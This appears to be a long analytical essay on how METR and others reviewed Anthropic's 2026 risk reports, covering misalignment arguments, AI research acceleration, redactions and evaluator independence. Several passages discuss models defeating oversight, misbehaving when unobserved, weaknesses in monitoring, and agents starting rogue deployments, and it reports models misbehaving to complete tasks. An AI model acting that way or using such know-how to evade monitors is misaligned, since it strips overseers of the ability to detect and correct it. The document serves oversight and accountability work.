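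The argument also had a flaw that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic treated the absence of full automation as enough to make the risk low. METR pointed out that models might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction of research, and that this could still speed up AI progress enormously.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it supports the conclusion but can't show that Anthropic had good grounds for it at the time.

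METR's grading system makes the argument look better than it was. METR calls a fault "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. It called none of the faults critical because it accepted the conclusion based on outside evidence. Without that evidence, METR says, it would have asked for much more information and would have called some of the faults critical if the replies had been inadequate.

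### The argument of August 2026

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, covered stronger models and made a longer argument. Its section on misalignment was mainly about Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic did not intend to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

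Anthropic sorts misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is misbehaviour that it already has reason to expect. Unknown pervasive misalignment would be a hidden tendency that affects the model across a broad range of situations. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in narrow circumstances, which testers might never create. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

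risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

It gives no numbers, only verbal ratings. Anthropic states them in a series of numbered claims:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Whether Anthropic would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
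| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Nearly everything in the table depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic's evidence is that in tests the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving only when they are unlikely to get caught. If Claim 1 is right, looking for hidden misalignment and not finding it is good evidence that there isn't any. Anthropic acknowledges that several of the other claims fail if Claim 1 is wrong, and it lists the possibility that these abilities are stronger than it believes among the report's limitations.

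Claim 2 is the easiest to accept. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but thinks they mostly do so to get a task done, without any larger aim. That makes a catastrophe unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a lot of smaller harms.

For Claim 3, Anthropic offers four reasons to doubt that severe, pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed: earlier models did not have it, a model that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned was not subtle about it, the training methods used for these models probably wouldn't produce it, and the pre-release assessment did not find it. Anthropic says two of these reasons make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", but concludes that together they make it "very unlikely".

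That step is legitimate if the four reasons are independent of one another. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 10%, and each reason cuts the odds by a factor of three. Four independent reasons would bring the chance down to about 0.14%. But the reasons overlap, because most of them assume that hidden misalignment would have shown up. If they amounted to a single reason, the chance would be 3.6%, about 26 times higher. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between, but readers can't tell where from Anthropic's wording.

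Claim 4 makes a similar argument about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and Anthropic is less confident of it. Testers have fewer chances to see such behaviour, so Anthropic relies partly on the argument that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough to do this.

In Claim 5, on prevention, Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to misbehave many times to cause reversible harm, that some attempts would happen where the company monitors, and that staff would notice at least one and step in. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of discovery, Anthropic would notice at least one of 30 attempts about 96% of the time. The calculation fails if the model can tell when it is unobserved, because it would then misbehave when discovery is least likely. The calculation also doesn't cover irreversible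 acts, for which a single success might be enough, so Anthropic argues separately that it would probably stop those.

Anthropic says only that prevention is "somewhat likely" in the case of unknown pervasive misalignment (Claim 6). Mowshowitz disputes even that, arguing that if a model had severe misalignment nobody had found, detection would already have failed, and the safeguards that depend on detection would probably fail too. He is right that the factors in Anthropic's formula aren't independent, because if hidden misalignment exists, Anthropic is probably bad at noticing it.

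The last two claims cover what the formula leaves out. Anthropic argues that its list of eight routes to catastrophe is adequate (Claim 7) and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low (Claim 8).

### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating of this risk because of recent cybersecurity incidents, though it did not say that any of its claims had failed. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating but chose the higher one because it had become less certain.

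This is a reasonable response to a surprise, because someone who has just found a gap in their argument should trust the whole argument a bit less, even before finding the faulty step. The incidents did not exactly follow any of the eight routes, but they were evidence about whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour, since it had found some of them only by searching old records.

Mowshowitz argues that the total risk could no longer be rated "very low", because the risk from engineered misalignment alone is rated "low" in Claim 8 and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He also notes that Anthropic retroactively changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". He is inclined to call the present risk "medium", and found the arguments less convincing than he had expected. Nobody has strictly defined these grades, so it is hard to say how far he and Anthropic disagree.

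### Why METR agreed with a case it found inadequate

The fourth review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October 2026. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its July models was low. But they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

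A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it is disposed to do something terrible, is able to do it, and gets past the people and systems that might stop it. If a model that tried would have a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding even without any safeguards, the risk is at most one in 1,000, even if nothing is known about its motives. METR could therefore accept the "low" risk rating while also finding that Anthropic was far from able to rule out misalignment with confidence.

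The same reasoning limits how long the verdict holds. If a later model would succeed half the time, almost all the reassurance has to come from its motives and the safeguards, the parts of the argument that METR found inadequate. Anthropic's models were improving quickly, and in September the company had already released Claude Opus 5.5, which the August report did not cover.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is probably their most damaging criticism, because a report of "low" risk is weak evidence if Anthropic would have reported the same for a much more dangerous model.

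After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, by contrast, the redactions had barely affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what monitoring misses would help anyone trying to evade it, including a model. But it could have stated in general terms that the examples were unfavourable.

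### Anthropic's power over what METR published

Anthropic could influence or block METR's reviews before publication. A mutual non-disclosure agreement let it check the first review in advance, though it made no changes. The two sides understood informally that Anthropic would look for leaks of confidential information and would not try to approve METR's conclusions.

By May 2026 the terms explicitly allowed Anthropic to block publication. Anthropic could also redact sensitive information, but METR could disclose that it had done so. In October Anthropic held both powers again and used neither, though Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing its comments. The non-disclosure agreement probably applied to the March review as well. Anthropic had more direct influence over the text of METR's shorter evaluations. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) worked under an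 unpaid agreement and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final version.

Even an unused veto can do harm, because a reviewer who wants to publish may soften a finding in advance. METR had some protection in the spring of 2026 because Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if the review had not appeared. METR said in May that it wanted to limit Anthropic's redaction rights, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected future reviews to have different terms.

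Anthropic could have blocked METR from publishing the words "far from adequate" but didn't, which is decent evidence that it tolerates criticism. But METR made that criticism in a review that judged the risk to be "low", and nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would treat a review that judged it to be high.

According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report when it came out.

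### Good judgement or shared assumptions

METR's four agreements with Anthropic might mean that Anthropic judges risk well but explains its judgement badly. This is quite plausible, because Anthropic's staff work with the models every day and know more than they can fit into a report. METR also reached the same conclusions partly from its own evidence. Anthropic corrected errors that METR raised, disclosed some that METR could not have found, and raised its own rating in August.

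But "low" was easy to get right while the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a careful developer rates low-risk models correctly 98% of the time. It will get four out of four right about 92% of the time, while a careless developer that always says "low" will do so every time. Four correct ratings of low-risk models therefore don't help anyone tell the two developers apart, and only a case in which the risk was high could.

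METR may also agree with Anthropic because the two think alike. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

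METR shared at least one assumption with Anthropic that an outsider rejected. In both sabotage reviews, METR accepted without objection that the overall risk of sabotage was low if the risk along each route Anthropic listed was low. Mowshowitz disputed the equivalent claim in the August report. He argued that a company that lists eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each one has shown little about dangers it didn't think of. He also objected that Anthropic counted only intentional harm, when a model can do great damage as a side effect of pursuing something else. METR may have had good reasons to accept the list, but a reviewer from the same circles as the company is likely to leave this sort of premise unchallenged.

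Shared assumptions can't explain why METR dismissed Anthropic's main evidence on automated research or doubted that its methods could detect a higher risk. In November 2026, with much greater access, METR went further and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a research threshold by July.

The most likely explanation is that METR and Anthropic were both right about these models simply because the models weren't capable enough. METR's criticisms are more informative than its agreement, because a reviewer with friends at the company has little reason to invent faults.

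Anthropic was also slow to fill the gaps that METR identified. In October 2025 METR recommended that it find ways to establish the upper limit of what its models could do, and make more predictions about their performance. In March 2026 METR criticised the Opus 4.6 report for lacking both. Such limits are hard to establish, and METR couldn't set one for Mythos 5 either. But although Anthropic had corrected its wording within weeks, it still lacked the evidence it most needed when its models became more capable.

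## Evaluators inside the company: the claim that research was not yet twice as fast

In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Outsiders can rarely compare such a claim with what the company wrote in private, but METR could. It worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October, and Anthropic let it read the private version of the August risk report. In that version the company was less sure that the speedup was below a factor of two.

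### Why a factor of two mattered

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, as reworded in July, requires AI progress to run at twice the rate expected without AI's help, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much. METR calls it an early warning threshold. The fear is that models could speed up the work of building better models, which would speed it up further, until nobody has time to test one model before the next arrives.

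Crossing the threshold activates Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay and makes an outside review compulsory if the risk report has significant redactions, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop. By concluding that it had not yet crossed the threshold, Anthropic kept outside review of its August report voluntary. It let METR review the report anyway, so it gained little in practice.

The speed of research had also become more important as evidence. In February Anthropic had relied mostly on a staff survey, which METR found inadequate. By August Anthropic's models scored too near the top of its best task-based tests for the tests to show much, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported on the day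 the risk report was published that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products.

### The private estimate and METR's 1.97

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the report. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private report's figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

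An acceleration figure is the ratio of the present pace to an earlier or expected one. The figures METR used came from the private report, so this example uses invented ones. If an indicator used to rise by 100 points a year and now rises by 197, the acceleration is 197 / 100 = 1.97, which is 1.5% short of two.

No one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from two. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, which is small for this kind of work. The chance that the true figure is above two is then about 44%. So although the central estimate was "less than two", the company knew only that the figure was "about two". Anthropic's belief that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low does favour saying "less than two". If the estimate was too high by 0.2, the chance of being above two drops to about 13%. But that belief was a judgement,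 and Anthropic still considered a figure above two plausible.

METR was right that "roughly two" is more informative. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of a speed-up of 1.2 times as well as one of 1.97. At 1.2, a year of research takes ten months, and at 1.97 it takes about six. Well-informed people had been assuming a speed-up near the lower figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop described above.) They could not have learned from "not yet by a factor of 2" that they were far off.

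This looks like a mild case of selective reporting. Anthropic published a true sentence but left out how uncertain the figure was and how close it was to the threshold. It did say that the speed-up was significant, and anyone worried about automated research already had reason to pay attention.

Secrecy doesn't explain the omission very well. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. These estimates may use different measures from the private August one, so they don't prove that Anthropic understated anything. But if Anthropic could publish "at least 1.5" in September, it could probably have published "just under two, possibly more" in August. Someone who followed only the public numbers would have seen the speed-up rise towards two over the autumn, although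 Anthropic's private estimate was already close to two in August.

### Low risk, with the warning threshold possibly crossed

METR published its review of this part of the August report on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by then.

These two findings are compatible. The threshold concerns how fast research is going, and fast research causes a catastrophe only if it produces something dangerous that nobody controls, so the threshold can be crossed while the risk is still low. But a warning has to come early to be useful, and readers of the August report got a "not yet" where METR would have said "maybe already".

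Anthropic soon moved towards METR's view. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus, in the same week as the review, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later in November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

METR's review came twelve weeks after the August report, which is faster than most audits. But if AI progress had doubled in speed, those twelve weeks would have brought about as much progress as 24 weeks at the old pace. Brinsa argues that when a model helps build its successor, oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. The public record also lags because outsiders date progress by launches. The company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it, and Anthropic never releases some models.

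### The terms announced in October

METR started this work on 12 August under terms it had agreed with Anthropic for the project. Anthropic announced a broader, longer-term arrangement on 15 October, two weeks before METR finished.

In September, Dario Amodei had proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, and promised that Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is generous because, as Gyges objected at the time, Anthropic can revoke METR's access, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

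Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". As worded there, the pledge is much weaker than Amodei's. A developer could satisfy it by hiring a consultancy that sees only selected documents and publishes nothing. The accord's value will depend on the access and publishing rights each company grants its evaluators.

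Anthropic gave METR more than that wording requires. Six METR staff got company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risk, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a report for the French technology site Clubic. Giving up the veto was a real concession, because Anthropic still held one over the misalignment review that METR published five days later.

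Anthropic did keep the power to remove material. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes this as authority over "certain sensitive findings", which suggests a limited set of categories. Both documents that METR published on 5 November describe a wider power to redact "any non-public information", which covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. That wider power may apply only to the engagement that began in August. If it also covers the new one, Anthropic could remove nearly all the evidence from a report, even though it can't suppress the report itself.

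METR's best protection is its right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR used that right on 5 November.

Anthropic's reason for using embedded evaluators is sensible. It says some evidence relevant to safety would help attackers or competitors if published, so it shows that evidence to outsiders, who publish their reasoning and conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they can't hold its shares. METR took no payment for the acceleration work, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Tests are hard to repeat when the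 evidence is kept inside the company.

### How fast research was going

The larger of the two documents, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), addresses how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI.

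The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the scores' rate of increase since October 2025 with the rate over roughly the previous 19 months. The table shows how much the answer varies with the question asked.

| How many times faster | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's scores since October 2025, in METR's main analysis |
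| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same growth under other reasonable ways of analysing the data |
| 1.4 | The same growth when METR included models from all developers |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks, using all its evidence |
| About 12 | How much faster Anthropic's staff thought AI made their own work, in informal polls |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty, which matter more. METR said most alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

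The conclusion that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast therefore depends heavily on evidence other than the index. Most, but not all, of METR's team accepted the conclusion. It applies to tasks with clear, gradable answers, and METR was unsure how far the gains carry over to messier work.

The figures of 12 and two can both be right. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, explains why. Suppose more computing power and better methods each used to supply half of AI progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of three, or ninefold. Cotra's own range for this step is four to nine, and rises to about ten after allowing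 for good ideas getting harder to find.

The polls are poor evidence because staff voted with emoji on Slack, and METR gave them little weight. But a developer that tells the public how much AI "speeds up our research" could honestly report any number from 1.4 to 12. That is a good reason to fix the measure in advance, as Anthropic's threshold tries to do.

Even with METR's numbers, it is debatable whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October. Cotra reads the policy as requiring only that AI plausibly explains a doubling, and concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A stricter reader could require AI alone to have doubled the pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase, the pace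 without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made research only 1.67 times as fast. The period METR used as its baseline may also have been slow for Anthropic, in which case the pace was less than double the company's fastest earlier rate. But if research was getting harder, progress without AI would have slowed, and AI's contribution would be larger than it looks.

Non-AI causes probably played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff reported "signs of life".

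### The redacted evidence

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

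Anthropic said it had aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, and that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He conceded that removing so much would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended the redactions because the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up. His reported remarks do not address the wording of the August report.

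Anthropic gave a good reason for the redactions. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing ways to speed it up would increase that danger. The redactions also don't look like an attempt to hide bad news, because the published conclusion was already alarming. But the same reason would justify removing almost anything useful about how the company works, and Anthropic decides what to remove while benefiting from keeping its methods secret. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

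Readers can assess the index themselves, but they have to trust METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic removed the reasons for it. They also have to trust METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this finding among the main results. METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

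METR in turn had to trust Anthropic. It worked from the company's records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic gave it more than it had expected but could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic stopped the check because of what METR found. But this division is a fairly direct measure of a company's priorities, and outsiders still have to rely on the company's own account of it.

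METR disclosed two pressures on its judgement. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

It would help to give the full version to a body that Anthropic can't shut out, and this could be done without revealing anything to rivals. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company and Amodei know about how fast AI research is accelerating.

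## An outside body states the risk: METR's report on four companies

An outside reviewer can judge a developer's argument, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports, or gather evidence and write its own risk statement. A reviewer that writes its own statement can choose the questions, instead of having to work mostly with the developer's, and can put the same questions to several companies. METR took this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May and covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

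The report covers AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) working inside these companies. METR assessed the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also told METR privately what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. METR combined this information with its own tests, system cards and the findings of testers who had probed Anthropic's defences from the inside.

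METR then wrote each company a private report. Each company chose which private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. This was an improvement, because in the same month Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of Anthropic's argument about automated research. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments.

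METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model just before release, so it could cover models that the companies were using only internally. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called this approach much more promising than the usual one for assessing misalignment risk, and said that deeper access had let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR wrote the progress report for its supporters, so it had a reason to present its work positively.

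### What METR concluded

METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful things the agents can do, motive is whether they might try, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

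In February, Anthropic had rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". METR's conclusion is compatible with that rating, since a small rogue deployment need not lead to a catastrophe. But it is more informative, because it specifies an event, separates what the agents could do from what they couldn't, and could be wrong in a way that people would notice. The word "plausibly" is still vague, since it could mean one chance in ten or one in two.

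METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The reassuring half of its conclusion therefore applies to the agents of early 2026 and can't be assumed to hold for the stronger models the companies have built since.

### What METR gave up for access

Any company could leave the project silently at any point before it approved the release of its private information, so a report on four companies would read the same if a fifth had joined and then left. If ten companies joined such a project, METR found something alarming at two of them, and one of those two left, the report would cover nine companies with one alarming case. The apparent rate would fall from 20% to 11%. In Grossman's theory, buyers distrust an unlabelled box of apples because they can see the box, but people can't distrust a company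 for leaving if they don't know that it joined.

The four companies could also remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR wrote that, apart from cases it noted, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledged that it had not noted the removal of some interesting supporting details.

METR explained that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It wrote that this had affected the design of the project and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety.

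Leaving out a weak side point is ordinary editing. It becomes a bias if METR kept equally weak points in a company's favor, and readers can't check whether it did. The missing comparisons probably matter more. A customer choosing between two developers, or a regulator deciding which to inspect first, needs to know which one monitors its agents less carefully. If outsiders can't tell, the least careful of the four companies loses nothing by failing to improve.

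METR stands by its conclusions. It also says the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability", and it wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to an assessor and to the public.

### Friends and former colleagues

Gyges argued in September 2026 that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it, and that its staff of about 35 can't watch a company of thousands that could withdraw their access at any time. Size is the weakest of these objections, because a small team can check a large organisation if it chooses freely what to look at, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did when they checked the auditors' readings. But the companies decide what to show METR.

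Gyges was attacking Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. METR once described its role much more modestly. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it called its early work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots and said it had not meant to claim that it was providing "meaningful oversight". METR has since taken on far more, but Gyges faults it for not correcting Amodei.

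METR's personal ties also extend to OpenAI. METR examined an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the field has always been small, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. That is true, but it means that the most competent evaluators will often have the most personal ties to the company they are evaluating.

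METR discloses some of its conflicts through AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. METR's report on the four companies credits a researcher who had previously left OpenAI, but that job doesn't appear in the report's checklist. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

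In November, METR was able to answer "No" to the same question despite one team member's job talks with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks anyway, which was more than the standard required.

### Who pays METR

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Gyges values these at millions of dollars and argues that an evaluator that relies on them isn't financially independent.

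Other critics look at what METR's donors own. In a September post on X, Bass (2026) alleged that METR depends on the growth of more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, which he said Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had put into the Good Ventures Foundation. He wrote that METR was in effect on Anthropic's payroll.

METR isn't on Anthropic's payroll. Its published list of donors, which is incomplete, doesn't include Good Ventures. Gyges traces an indirect link through Coefficient Giving, a major funder of non-profit work on AI. Coefficient's main backers have invested in Anthropic. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects that both sides expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this is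 unproven. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

METR's list of donors includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund mostly directs the money of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, so some of METR's funding comes from people who invested in Anthropic. METR doesn't say what shares its donors hold.

The direct financial motive looks small even if Bass is right about the shares, which he values at $7.7 billion. If a harsh report from METR cut Anthropic's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $77 million. If the foundation gives away 5% of its assets each year, it would have $3.85 million less to give annually, and if 1% of its grants reached METR, METR would lose $38,500 a year. METR could lose far more if a donor who disliked a report ended its support.

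Bass also alleges that the same donors profit from spreading fear of AI. An evaluator with that motive would exaggerate the risk, while one protecting Anthropic's share price would play it down, so it is hard to say which way the donors' interests would push METR.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a sensible test, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Staff should imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about an evaluator of BP and Shell whose money came from charities funded by oil investors. Many reasonable outsiders would trust such an evaluator less. But METR applies the test to itself, and Gyges makes the practical suggestion that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public.

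METR's record is the best evidence in its favour. It has criticised Anthropic's risk reports and told readers how much evidence Anthropic redacted. In October 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. An evaluator that wanted only to please these companies would not have published all of these criticisms and findings.

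METR says that its need for good relations with the companies changed some of what it published, but nobody has shown that donors' shares did. Replacing its donors would therefore leave the best-documented problem in place, because the companies would still control METR's access.

### Cotra's case for publishing evidence first

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but her essays give her own views. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditors "verifying" developers' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She thinks companies and outside investigators should first produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the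 risk and looking for ways to test them.

Part of her argument is that researchers at rival companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details in private is legally and socially hard. Those documents seldom contain enough detail for others to copy the methods. Published evidence would also let scientists outside the industry help set standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain less than company employees do from moving fast.

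Her last point applies to the dispute about METR. If an evaluator publishes its evidence and methods, readers can see whether it did a good job, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could judge its reasoning.

The difficulty is that the companies hold the evidence. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published its heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. She thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to the ideal, but even there METR withheld its prompts and code.

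Publishing more evidence makes a lenient evaluator easier to recognise, but it doesn't change who selects, pays or dismisses the evaluator. A company would still decide whether to give METR access and could still withdraw it, and donors would still fund METR's work.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put more weight on verification. They argue that openness alone can't be enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential and outsiders need experts to interpret them. They want auditors to see this material and report how confident they are in their conclusions, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

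- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this as the minimum for all frontier developers, meaning those at or near the leading edge.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more private information, so they depend less on the company's word and can assess risks across the whole company. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
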